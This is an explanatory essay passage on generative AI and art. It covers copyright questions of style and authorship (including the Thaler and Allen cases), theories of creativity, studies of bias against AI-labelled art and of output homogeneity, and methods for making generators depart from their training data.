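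Liang and Lu suggest that genre fiction and commercial films may be light-tailed, and avant-garde art and literary fiction heavy-tailed, though they do not measure this. The studies they cite find heavy tails in film revenue, citations and attention to artworks, but a bestseller can earn a thousand times as much as another novel without being very different from it.

### What the test would catch

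On its own, the test Liang and Lu propose would permit some word-for-word copies. In the example, it would permit a copy of the work at 4, because the generator can also reach 4 by blending the works at 2 and 7. But they would keep the present test of substantial similarity alongside their own, so the copy would still infringe. Their test would then only add to what authors can claim, so it matters who would gain.

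Artists with a recognisable style might gain little, because an illustrator's style appears in hundreds of pictures, and removing one leaves the generator plenty of others to learn from. To protect her style, a court would have to remove her whole catalogue. Liang and Lu allow for this in an extension of their model. If one person made both the work at 7 and the work at 10, removing both would leave the range from 1 to 4, and every output above 4 would depend on her works. With separate claims for each work, she could object only to outputs above 7.

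Combining works in this way makes claims grow faster than the number of works. Liang and Lu note that this would strengthen class actions. A group could become large enough that almost every output depended on it. They leave open what happens when the group grows along with the collection.

New works can also eliminate an infringement claim. An output at 9 infringes the work at 10. But if somebody publishes that output and the developer adds it to the training data, the permissible set grows from [2, 7] to [2, 9]. Enough infringing outputs could therefore make later imitations lawful, unless courts excluded unlawful works from the comparison. Writers of romance or spy novels would be especially exposed, because their works closely resemble many others. Judge Chhabria thought these same writers were the most vulnerable to market dilution.

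Proving dependence for a real model would be difficult. Retraining the model without the work is the most direct method, but it is usually far too expensive. Liang and Lu suggest approximating it by making the model forget particular data, or by comparing it with models that other developers trained without the work. Even a perfect experiment would need a different definition of dependence, because a language model assigns some tiny probability to almost any text. A court would have to decide how much less likely the output must become when the work is removed.

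Real models also lack the preservation property, since they can reproduce very little of most works in their training data.

Liang and Lu acknowledge that their definition could apply equally to human creativity. Under it, the first painters to follow a breakthrough would infringe the work that inspired them, while painters who arrived after the style had become common would not. A legislature could limit the test to machines, but it would still need to explain why the same picture was lawful from a person and unlawful from a program. Dependence seems better suited to another use they mention, deciding who deserves credit or a share of the revenue. Infringement is all or nothing, but a share can be small when dependence is slight or uncertain.

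### The defence of leaving style free

Liang and Lu cite the legal scholar Matthew Sag among those who defend the existing rule. On this view, copyright deliberately leaves people free to imitate a style, and generative AI has not exposed an oversight in the law. Exclusive rights over style would be hard to define and could give a few creators control over large areas of art. The artists' argument is limited because most people who work in a style don't use AI, and a right broad enough to stop AI imitation would probably restrict them too.

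Mantegna (2024), in *ARTificial*, argues that expanding copyright would not reliably help artists even if their complaint is justified. She has "no doubt" that AI systems threaten creative workers' livelihoods by using their work to mimic their styles, but she expects publishers, studios and other intermediaries to capture much of the money from stronger rights. Individual artists can also rarely afford to enforce their rights. She cites an estimate that an average copyright case costs $278,000 from pretrial through appeal, while the average full-time author earned $17,500 from writing in 2015.

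Her point about intermediaries applies especially to style. An illustrator who sells the copyright in her pictures can still draw new ones in the same style. If style were property she could sell, a publisher might buy it along with the pictures and then stop her from drawing in it.

These are good reasons not to create a general right in style, but they leave the illustrator in the earlier example with lost income and no claim over the outputs. Trademark law may help her if a company uses her name in advertising, and she may be able to challenge the copying of her pictures for training. Neither helps if the developer trained lawfully and the publisher describes her style without naming her. Mantegna mentions taxes, culture funds and a universal basic income as other ways to support artists, but leaves their design to later work.

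## Can a generated work be original in the eyes of the law?

The publisher who gets 20 book covers from an image generator may want to stop competitors from using them. Its right to do so under American law depends on whether a person is the author of the covers, not on how different they look from earlier ones. *Feist* requires only independent creation and a little creativity. Many generated pictures look creative enough, but it is harder to show that the creativity came from a person.

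Jason Allen's dispute with the U.S. Copyright Office illustrates how little novelty matters. Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, and it won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. When the Office refused to register it, Allen argued that nobody could call a prize-winning picture "garden variety". In the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers replied that the Office does not consider novelty or artistic merit and had never found the picture insufficiently creative. The Office objected that Allen was claiming material he had not authored.

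### A machine as the author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with the U.S. Copyright Office and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. He told the Office that the machine had made the picture autonomously. The Office refused to register it. A federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

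The appeals court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and an application must give the author's nationality or home country. These rules make little sense if the author is a machine. Other appeals courts had already rejected claims based on a wildflower garden, a monkey's photographs and messages attributed to divine beings.

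The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That left the D.C. Circuit's decision in place. The denial was not a ruling on the merits (Hicks Johnson, *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI’s Authorship Question*), and the Court could still consider human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*).

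Thaler claimed no creative role for himself, so the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. That question is more important in practice, because most people who use a generator at least write a prompt.

### Prompts, drawings and arrangements

The U.S. Copyright Office gave the fullest official answer in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025). It concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control to make them authors of the output. The Office compared prompting to commissioning a painting, where describing the work, even in detail, does not make someone its author unless the artist carries out the instructions mechanically. In one older case, a man who told a printer exactly how to combine a set of maps could be the author of the result because the printer had not changed the substance of what he wanted.

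The Office tested this by asking Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified the lighting, the weather and a setting of detailed wood. Gemini left out the wood and supplied everything the prompt had not mentioned, including the cat's breed, its pose and a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the second time. The Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over them.

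Not everyone accepts this. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a user should count as the author if the instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect that user's original conception. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) calls the Office's conclusion on prompts "too broadly stated". The cat experiment shows that a prompt leaves a great deal open, but not that it determines nothing. If a very long prompt describes a scene in enough detail to count as expression, and that detail appears in the picture, it is not obvious why the user should have no claim to that part.

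When someone feeds their own drawing or other work into a generator, the U.S. Copyright Office recognizes their copyright in any part of it that is still perceptible in the output. People can also claim copyright in their selection and arrangement of generated material, or in creative changes they make to it. Four decisions show how this works.

| Work | What the person contributed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
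| *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book | Text, and the selection and arrangement of Midjourney pictures | Registered for the text and arrangement, not the pictures |
| *Rose Enigma*, a picture | A drawing of a mask with roses, plus a prompt | Registered for the parts of the drawing still visible |
| *Suryast*, a picture | A photograph, which an AI app redrew in the style of *The Starry Night* | Refused |
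| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture | At least 624 prompts, then edits | Refused |

The Office's decisions on the comic book and Allen's picture differed because of how much each person claimed, not how much AI each had used. Kris Kashtanova, who made the comic, had also used hundreds or thousands of prompts, and the Office did not accept Kashtanova as the author of the individual pictures. It registered only the text and the arrangement. The Office had told Allen it would consider registering his edits if he excluded what Midjourney had made, but he insisted on claiming the whole picture.

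More of the original could still be seen in *Rose Enigma* than in *Suryast*. The outline of the mask and the positions of the leaves remained visible in *Rose Enigma*, but the Office found that *Suryast* did not clearly show the photograph it was based on.

### Allen's case

Each of Allen's prompts produced four pictures, so he had nearly 2,500 to consider, plus variations on the ones he liked. He then edited his favourite in Photoshop and increased its resolution. He would not give the Office his prompts, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick. He sued in Colorado in 2024, and the case may produce the first American court ruling on whether extensive prompting can amount to authorship.

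Law360 reports that in August 2025 Allen compared his use of Midjourney to using a camera. The Supreme Court held in 1884 that a photographer can be an author even though a machine makes the picture. Allen also argues that artists have always been able to keep lucky accidents, and cites a 1951 decision suggesting that a copyist who slips when startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the slip as original work.

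The U.S. Copyright Office answers that the photographer in the 1884 case posed the sitter and arranged the costume and lighting, and that a copyist's mistake is at least the copyist's own. It also relies on Midjourney's user guide, which warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. In another of the guide's examples, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different green owls. Allen's many prompts help him less than he suggests, because they show that he worked hard, which does not count, and are also a sign that he could not get the picture he wanted by asking for it.

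A ruling in Allen's case may be of limited use for newer software. Allen made his picture in 2022, when he could only accept a whole image or try again. The government's lawyers say the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Such tools could make it much easier to show who determined a particular element. The government also argues that if Allen wins, the court can only send his application back for reconsideration. His motion was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

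### China, Britain and the European Union

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected a picture a user had made with Stable Diffusion. Like American courts, it required a human author, but it considered the user to be one. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court reasoned that the user's selection of more than 150 prompts, together with later adjustments, reflected personal expression and intellectual achievement. The Office refused Allen registration even though he had used more than four times as many prompts. The Beijing court treated repeated prompting as a series of creative choices, while the Office treats it as a series of attempts. The Beijing ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

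British law is unusual because it protects computer-generated works that have no human author. A 1988 statute treats the person who makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author, and protection lasts 50 years from when the work was made. It is unclear whether that person would be the user who types the prompt or the company that built the generator. No court had applied the rule to AI when the government reviewed it in 2022. The government kept the rule because it could not tell whether removing it would help or harm innovation, and asked about computer-generated works again in a consultation it opened in December 2024.

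In the European Union, most member states told the Council in 2024 that existing copyright principles were adequate. They agreed that only a natural person can be an author and that an AI-generated work may qualify for copyright if the human input was significant. A Czech court held the same year that an AI tool cannot be an author. These positions fit the EU's general test for originality, which requires free and creative choices. A user who wrote a long prompt could point to choices, but would still need to show that they are visible in the generated picture.

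### Does changing the model count as creative control?

Some artists change the generator itself instead of just writing prompts. In network bending, an artist alters the calculations inside a trained network as it produces a picture. Other methods let the artist set how far the output strays from the training data. There is no ruling yet on whether either approach gives the artist control over the expression or only over the process, so any answer has to be inferred from how the Copyright Office treats prompts and settings.

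Suppose a generator has a dial that runs from 0, for pictures typical of its training data, to 10, for very unusual ones. An artist asks for a harbour and turns the dial to 7. The setting may change every part of the picture, but she has decided only that it should be fairly strange, not where the boats go or what is strange about them. On the Office's reasoning, the setting is probably an idea or an instruction, and her control is over the process. Allen also adjusted Midjourney's optional settings, and the Office still found that he had not authored the output. Even if the harbour looks like no earlier picture, that would not help her claim authorship.

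An artist who alters the network could have a better claim. Suppose she discovers that strengthening one group of units makes the masts taller and tilts them to the left, and she uses this to make the particular pattern of leaning masts that she had planned. She has then determined something visible in the picture. It should not matter that other details surprised her, because the U.S. Copyright Office says that authorship depends on the degree of human control, not on whether the result was predictable. Jackson Pollock, for example, could not control exactly where the paint landed, but he chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his own body, and the Office accepts that he was the author of his paintings.

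Her claim would be much weaker if she had altered units at random until she liked a picture, which is close to what the Office says Allen did. Even in the stronger case, she could claim only the pattern of masts, because the base model supplied the water, the sky and the rest of the boats. Other artists could use the same alteration to tilt masts in their own pictures, since copyright does not protect methods.

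To support her claim, she could generate the harbour twice from the same starting noise, once with the alteration and once without. Comparing the two images would show what the alteration changed. Turning the dial can also change the whole picture, so she would still need evidence that she directed the change, such as a sketch of the masts made beforehand.

The U.S. Copyright Office examined how Allen made his picture, even though this kind of evidence may seem to conflict with a rule it cites against him, that courts judge the final product and not the process. The most sensible reading is that the process can show who determined the expression, but the skill and labour involved don't count by themselves. If an artist spent a year studying a network, that year would therefore count only if the result appeared in the picture.

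Suppose she makes 10,000 pictures with the altered network and keeps the best one. The Office agrees with a comment from Columbia University's Kernochan Center that choosing a single output is not a creative act. Picking one picture from 1,000 is equivalent to about 10 yes-or-no decisions, and picking one from 10,000 is equivalent to about 13, so searching ten times as many pictures adds only about three decisions. No court measures creativity this way, but this calculation helps explain why a long search is weak evidence of authorship.

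If she keeps 60 pictures and arranges them in a book, she can probably claim the selection and order, as Kashtanova did. Reprinting the book would then infringe, but putting one of the pictures on a poster would not. Two or three pictures would usually be too few for such a claim. She could also retouch individual pictures and claim the changes, if they were creative enough.

Her safest option would be to start with a drawing of her own. The Office registered a song by the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke. His team had built a voice model from his old recordings and used it to turn another singer's performance into Travis's voice. The Office considered the model a tool because it had not generated the expression, and the other singer's phrasing and dynamics remained in the song. An altered network could preserve the artist's drawing in the same way, but the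 more it transforms the drawing, the less of it anyone can recognise. A strong alteration could therefore produce a more novel picture and leave her with less to claim, as happened with *Suryast*.

She might have a stronger claim abroad. Altering a network sounds very much like making the arrangements necessary for a work, as the British statute requires, and under the Beijing court's reasoning she could point to a long series of adjustments.

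### Should the law protect generated works?

Supporters of protection told the U.S. Copyright Office that it would encourage people to create more works and that businesses need to know what they own. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub warned that uncertainty undermines the commercial value of works made with AI tools. Others feared the United States would fall behind countries with more generous rules, or wanted to help people with disabilities create. Some proposed a separate, more limited right, perhaps with a shorter term than copyright.

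Opponents replied that a machine does not need an incentive to produce pictures, and that its developer already has patents, trade secrets and copyright in the software. The AI company Hugging Face told the Office that the hope of owning outputs drives very little innovation in generative AI. Opponents also feared that protection would encourage people to flood the market with generated works. Universal Music Group, which has an interest in the matter, said that an estimated 170 million generated tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties.

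The Office found the case for new protection unpersuasive and recommended no change to the law. That seems right for pictures that cost almost nothing to make, since people already produce them in huge numbers. The incentive argument is stronger for an artist who spends a year altering a network, because competitors could copy her best pictures for free. But a right based on that year of work would revive the "sweat of the brow" theory that the Supreme Court rejected in *Feist*, and it would be hard to draft one that excluded people who had only typed a prompt.

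The lack of protection may also help human artists a little. If the publisher in the earlier example uses a generated picture on a cover, it can claim copyright in the title design and perhaps the layout, but a competitor could copy the picture onto another book. A publisher that wants exclusive rights in the picture still has a reason to pay the illustrator $500.

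## What does imitation do to artistic value and variety?

A publisher that could own a generated picture outright might still hire an illustrator because it thinks her work is better. Critics of generative art complain that a generated work has little artistic worth and, separately, that large numbers of generated works make culture more uniform. Either complaint could be true without the other, since a model might produce excellent book covers that all look alike, or varied covers that are all bad.

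### Boden's account of creativity

Margaret Boden's account of creativity is a standard starting point for judging a single work. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas, which include pictures, stories and jet engines. Elsewhere she adds that the ideas must be surprising. She distinguishes personal creativity, where the idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where no one has had it before. The second of the two poets in *Feist*, who unknowingly wrote a poem that already existed, was creative only in the personal sense.

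Boden describes three ways of reaching new ideas. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Macbeth speaks of sleep knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Exploration works within the rules of a style to find out what they allow, as when an artist paints another impressionist picture. Transformation changes one of the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé had to give up the assumption that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene was a ring. In a piece for IAI, Boden gives the example of cubism, which dropped the rule that a portrait has a single viewpoint, so Picasso could paint a woman with both eyes on the same side of her face.

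Imitation suits exploration well, since training rewards a new landscape that fits the existing ones. The mosaics of training patches in Kamb and Ganguli's theory are simple combinations. Some researchers have built generators to break with established styles, but imitation suits transformation badly because training penalizes a new kind of picture as an error. Imitative generators resemble most artists in this respect. Boden thinks the vast majority of historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploration, and that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring.

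Boden thought the main difficulty for computers was producing something valuable. A program can produce new combinations endlessly, but most will be senseless unless something selects the good ones, and in 2009 she thought computers lacked the cultural knowledge to do this. That part of her account is now out of date, because language models have absorbed much of this knowledge from their training data. Imitation is therefore useful as well as limiting. A model trained on pictures that people chose to make and keep learns some of their standards, and a generator that departs from those pictures probably loses some of that guidance.

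### Originality as an achievement

Boden's definition is about ideas, but critics who praise a painter's originality usually mean something the painter did. In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton defends this view by asking why a forgery disappoints us. In 1937 an authority on Dutch art praised a newly unveiled painting as Vermeer's masterpiece, but Han van Meegeren had forged it. His later confession did not change how the painting looked.

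Dutton argues that every artwork is partly a performance, and that a forgery misrepresents what the artist achieved. He imagines a listener who loves a dazzling piano recording until he learns that the pianist played it slowly and engineers sped it up. The sound has not changed, but the listener was admiring a feat that nobody performed. Similarly, a generated picture in the illustrator's style may look as good as hers even though nobody making it solved the problems she solved to develop that style.

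However, Dutton thought that new technology could change what counts as an achievement. If audiences came to admire skilful changes of tempo in a recording, the engineer would deserve the credit. In *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, Cross applies this idea to AI art and describes two kinds of achievement. An artist may guide a generator towards a good picture, as Jason Allen did through prompts and later editing, or may use a generator to investigate how it represents the world. For *Critically Extant* (2022), Sofia Crespo used a generator to make pictures of endangered or extinct species, and the results looked very little like the real animals. Her achievement was to show this difference, which people would overlook if they judged the pictures only by their beauty.

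Some philosophers go further and say creativity requires conscious aims. Berys Gaut gives the example of someone who knocks over paints, which happen to form a beautiful and original picture on a canvas. We would not call that person creative. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that generative systems produce genuinely new things, but argues that their rules only model agency and do not give the systems any.

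Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, reply that creativity is an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things, and that aims are only one kind of evidence for it. This explains Gaut's case, because one lucky spill does not show that the person could do it again, whereas a generator can produce good pictures repeatedly. Their other argument, that the phrase "creative AI" has become more common in books and news, is weaker because, as they acknowledge, some writers may use the phrase to deny that AI is creative.

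This dispute matters less when a person with aims uses the generator, and the question becomes how much that person contributes. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) argues that art results from making many choices. By his rough count, a writer makes 10,000 choices in a 10,000-word story but only 100 in a 100-word prompt. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done or by mimicking one of them.

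The film director Bennett Miller is a difficult case for this argument. He repeatedly revised his instructions to DALL-E 2 and generated more than 100,000 images to get 20 for an exhibition. Picking one image from every 5,000 takes few decisions, so most of his contribution must have come from the revisions. Chiang finds the images striking but thinks Miller used the program for something it was not designed to do.

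Counting choices also gives odd results for some human art. Marcel Duchamp made very few choices, though remarkable ones, when he signed a factory-made urinal and submitted it for exhibition as *Fountain*. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, takes the middle position that AI art is real but not revolutionary.

Chiang does not think art has to be unlike everything before it. An apology can mean something even though millions of people have used the same words, because of who is saying it and why. If he is right, making a generator depart further from its training data would not make its output more valuable unless the departure expressed something a person wanted to say.

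### What an AI label does to people's ratings

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary imitation, readers did not know which passages came from a machine. Other researchers show people the same work under different labels to find out how much the supposed maker matters.

A meta-analysis by de Rooij combined experiments, published from January 2017 to September 2024, on how people respond to visual art they believe AI made. Across 27 studies, this belief slightly lowered people's emotional responses and valuations. It had a moderate negative effect on judgments about knowledge and meaning, and a small effect on basic perception, which only six studies measured. The size of the bias varied with age, which suggests that it may change between generations.

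The effect of a "human" label can be small compared with that of differences between the works themselves. In *Humans versus AI*, a 2023 experiment, the label raised liking by 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.32). Whether the painting was representational made a difference of 0.75 points.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) tested how authorship labels affect readers' judgments of writing. The 556 human participants saw passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one story in many styles, and versions by GPT-4, with no labels, correct labels or false ones. They showed a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards text labelled as human, or 0.28 on Cohen's h, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Thirteen AI models doing the same task showed a bias of 34.3 points, or 0.70.

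Researchers usually explain the human bias by saying that people value effort and a connection with the maker. That explanation fits the AI models poorly. They may just be repeating and exaggerating an attitude that is common in their training text.

Describing AI as an assistant reduces the penalty but does not remove it. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, another study from 2023, people valued work described as a collaboration between an artist and an AI program more than AI-made work but less than human-made work.

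These experiments isolate the effect of a belief well because the work stays the same. But as *Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out, they cannot show what people assume about a work's origin when nobody tells them. They are also poor evidence about imitation, because an "AI" label identifies a picture's maker, not how closely the picture follows earlier ones. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether people would value generated art more if it departed further from its training data.

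### Two sales at Christie's

The art market has sometimes paid high prices for works because AI made them. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred portrait of an imaginary man, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The French collective Obvious made it with a GAN trained on 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th centuries. Artnet News' *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations, Fetching $432,500* reports that it was the only lot in the sale without a named artist. In place of a signature, Obvious printed the GAN's loss function, the formula that training tries to optimise, which expresses the goal of imitation mathematically.

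Few critics admired the picture. Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie's Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence* quotes Jerry Saltz calling it "100 percent generic", and the artist Mario Klingemann, who works with GANs, called it horrible. The price makes more sense as payment for owning the first work of its kind sold by a major auction house. That distinction depended on when the portrait was sold, so even an entirely conventional portrait could have it, and a better one sold a year later would not.

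People also disputed whose achievement the picture was. Robbie Barrat, then 19, had put his code online under an open-source licence, and Obvious used it. Hugo Caselles-Dupré of Obvious agreed that the group had changed little of the code but said that getting it to work took a lot of effort. According to Fortune (2018), Barrat complained that he had asked for credit after seeing the images for sale. His licence let others use the code, so his complaint was mainly about recognition. The dispute shows that Dutton's question is hard to apply when the painters of 15,000 portraits, a programmer and a collective all contributed to one picture.

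Christie's held its first sale devoted to AI art, *Augmented Intelligence*, from 20 February to 5 March 2025. Almost 6,500 people signed an open letter asking it to cancel the sale. They objected that many of the works were made with models trained on copyrighted art without a licence, and that the companies behind those models had exploited artists and were building products that compete with them. Christie's replied that the artists in the sale had established practices and were using AI to enhance their work.

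Brady (2025) reports in *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000* that the sale went ahead and raised $728,784. This was above the low estimate of $600,000, but the total includes buyers' fees and the estimate does not. Twenty-eight of the 34 lots sold. One work by Refik Anadol brought in $277,200, or 38% of the total, while the lot with the highest estimate, by Pindar Van Arman, did not sell. These results are respectable but are weak evidence about demand for AI art in general, especially since some lots were computer drawings from as early as 1966.

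The letter's complaint about training did not apply equally to every work. Downey (2025), in *If we fully engage with how generative AI works*, defends Anadol, who used 1.2 million images from the International Space Station, and Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, who made their own training pictures. In these pictures, Herndon and Dryhurst exaggerated features such as Herndon's red hair, and the model's pictures of her became increasingly outlandish. This is a good answer to the charge that they were copying other artists, but it answers the complaint about licences less completely, because if they began with a general image generator, its base model may still have learned from unlicensed work.

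### Better stories that are more alike

The second complaint, that AI makes culture more uniform, concerns collections of works. Doshi and Hauser (2024) provided early experimental evidence for it in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked people to write short stories and gave some of them access to ideas from a language model. A separate group of 600 people evaluated the 293 stories and, on average, rated those with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable. The less creative writers gained most. But the stories with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

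Both results can hold at once. Suppose 100 writers enter a competition and would use 80 different plots on their own. With a chatbot's help, their average score rises from 5 to 6 out of 10, but half of them use the same plot. Each writer has a good reason to use the chatbot, but someone who reads all the entries finds less variety.

The experiment compared writers who could get ideas from AI with writers who could not. It therefore cannot show whether a shared book of story ideas by a human author would have had the same effect. It also tested a model that is now old, on a single writing task, so it does not show how much professional novelists' work would converge over several years.

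### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They reported 25 of the models in detail. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists, giving two answers with nearly the same meaning a score close to 1.

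In 79% of cases, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers overlapped word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a varied set of answers would get. Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs of answers scored 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored about 0.7. Depending on how the researchers identified different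 ideas, 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in one of the original experiments. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the original study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had found that metaphors for time formed two visible groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer's team used a language model to label what each metaphor compared time to, both in new answers from 15 models and in the original study's answers from 43 models.

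| Time compared to | New answers (750) | Original answers (2,150) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares overlap. The labels confirm that one idea dominates, but they do not support the description of two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, and time was among the least varied, so it is a poor guide to the others.

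Neither study compared the models with people. Writers have likened time to a river since antiquity, and most people might give the same answer if asked for a single metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of them came from language models. The results show that the models repeat themselves, but without a reliable human sample they can't show whether the models are less varied than the people they might replace.

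### Where the sameness might come from

A perfect imitator would preserve variety. Given the toy collection of portraits, landscapes, still lifes and abstracts, it would keep producing each kind at its original rate. It would never add a fifth kind, so a culture that relied on it would stop developing, but it would not become more uniform. If rivers appear more often in models' writing than in their training data, the models are imitating that data badly.

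The table shows two ways this could happen. In the "tail cut off" column, the generator drops the least likely options, which together make up the last 10% of probability. In the "favourites boosted" column, the developer's tuning strengthens whatever is already popular, represented here by cubing each share and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| | Training distribution | Tail cut off | Favourites boosted |
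|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 40% | 44% | 64% |
| Landscapes | 30% | 33% | 27% |
| Still lifes | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| Abstracts | 10% | 0% | 1% |

Jiang and colleagues ran their main language-model experiments with top-p sampling at 90%, which excludes the least likely options for each token and keeps the most likely ones that together make up 90% of the probability. This setting may account for some of the sameness they measured. When they tried a different setting designed to increase variety, 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7 for similarity, so top-p is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

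Training on people's preferences could make some answers more common than equally good alternatives if the scoring system rates them higher. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with automatic scores, including some from the reward models that developers use in this training. The automatic scores matched people's ratings less closely when people thought the answers were of similar quality. This is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it, because correlations tend to fall whenever the items compared are nearly equal. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and also mention training data, memorisation and contamination, such as text from one model ending up in another's training data.

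Prompts also affect variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective rank of the combined answers, a measure of how many directions their meanings spread in, from 43.7 to 120.2. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not increase significantly, and many more answers could not be classified, so part of the gain may be more unusual wording.

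Users can also narrow or widen the range of results through what they ask for and what they keep. If a generator offers 20 varied book covers and every publisher picks the one with a lone figure on a hill, the covers in bookshops will look alike. An artist may instead use a program to go beyond their habits. Boden reports that Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON produced colour schemes that Cohen would not have had the courage to use. But Cohen built AARON on rules for drawing and colouring, so its success does not show that a generator trained to imitate existing pictures would also widen an artist's range.

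## How can a generator be made to depart from its training data?

The usual training goal penalizes a generator for producing a new kind of picture, so anyone who wants one has to change the goal or alter the trained model. Artists and programmers had been doing both for some years when Sebastian Berns and Simon Colton, who study computational creativity, introduced the term "active divergence" in 2020. "Divergence" is used here in its statistical sense and does not refer to psychologists' theories of divergent thinking.

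It is easy to make a generator depart from its training data, since a program that outputs random static has left the training distribution completely, but it is much harder to do so and still get pictures that somebody might want.

### Eight families of methods

Broad and colleagues sorted the methods known in 2021 into eight families. The last column of the table excludes data used to train any existing model that a method starts from.

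| Family | What changes | Further data |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Nothing in the model; a program looks for outputs unlike the training data | None |
| Inspiring set | The training goal | A collection of works, used as a reference |
| Training without data | The training goal; networks learn from each other | None in the strictest versions |
| Divergent fine-tuning | The base model's weights, through more training | Sometimes |
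| Chaining models | The route; one model's output becomes the next one's input | Often small sets that the artist collected |
| Network bending | The calculations inside a base model as it runs | None |
| Network blending | The weights or predictions of several models, mixed together | None |
| Model rewriting | Selected weights or connections, edited directly | None, or a few examples |

Novelty search works because no real model fits its data exactly. In one early example, researchers trained a network on handwritten digits, mapped what it could generate and threw away everything that matched a real digit. They were left with invented symbols, the fifth kind of picture in the toy collection. The network had produced these by accident, and the search only picked them out.

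Blending works best on models derived from the same original model. If a developer fine-tunes a face generator on another set of pictures, the weights of the old and new versions still correspond, so an artist can average them. If a weight is 2.0 in the old version and 4.0 in the new one, a blend of three-quarters old and one-quarter new sets it to 2.5. Artists have also swapped whole layers, for example to combine photographic skin texture with the facial structure of Japanese woodblock prints.

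A generator can be made to depart from its training data by changing its trained weights, either to produce a chosen effect or at random. One research team edited a sample picture to put a hat on a horse, then adjusted a single layer of the model until it generally produced horses with hats. For *Neural Glitch*, Mario Klingemann randomly altered, deleted or swapped trained weights.

### Creative adversarial networks

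In an ordinary GAN, the generator is trained only on whether its pictures pass for real ones. In *CAN*, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) added a second signal, about style, to make a creative adversarial network. They drew on the psychologist Colin Martindale, who argued that artists keep making their work more stimulating because audiences get used to it, but change it as little as they can because too much novelty puts people off. The network should therefore produce pictures that look like art but don't fit an established style.

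The team used 75,753 paintings from the website WikiArt, each labelled with one of 25 styles, such as Baroque or Pop Art. Training repeats these steps:

1. The discriminator learns to separate real paintings from generated ones and to name the style of the real ones.
2. The generator turns random noise into a picture, without access to the paintings.
3. The discriminator estimates the probability that the picture is a real painting, and the probability that it belongs to each style.
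4. The generator's weights change to raise the first probability and to make the style probabilities more equal.

The last step uses a style-ambiguity loss, a penalty that is smallest when every style is equally likely:

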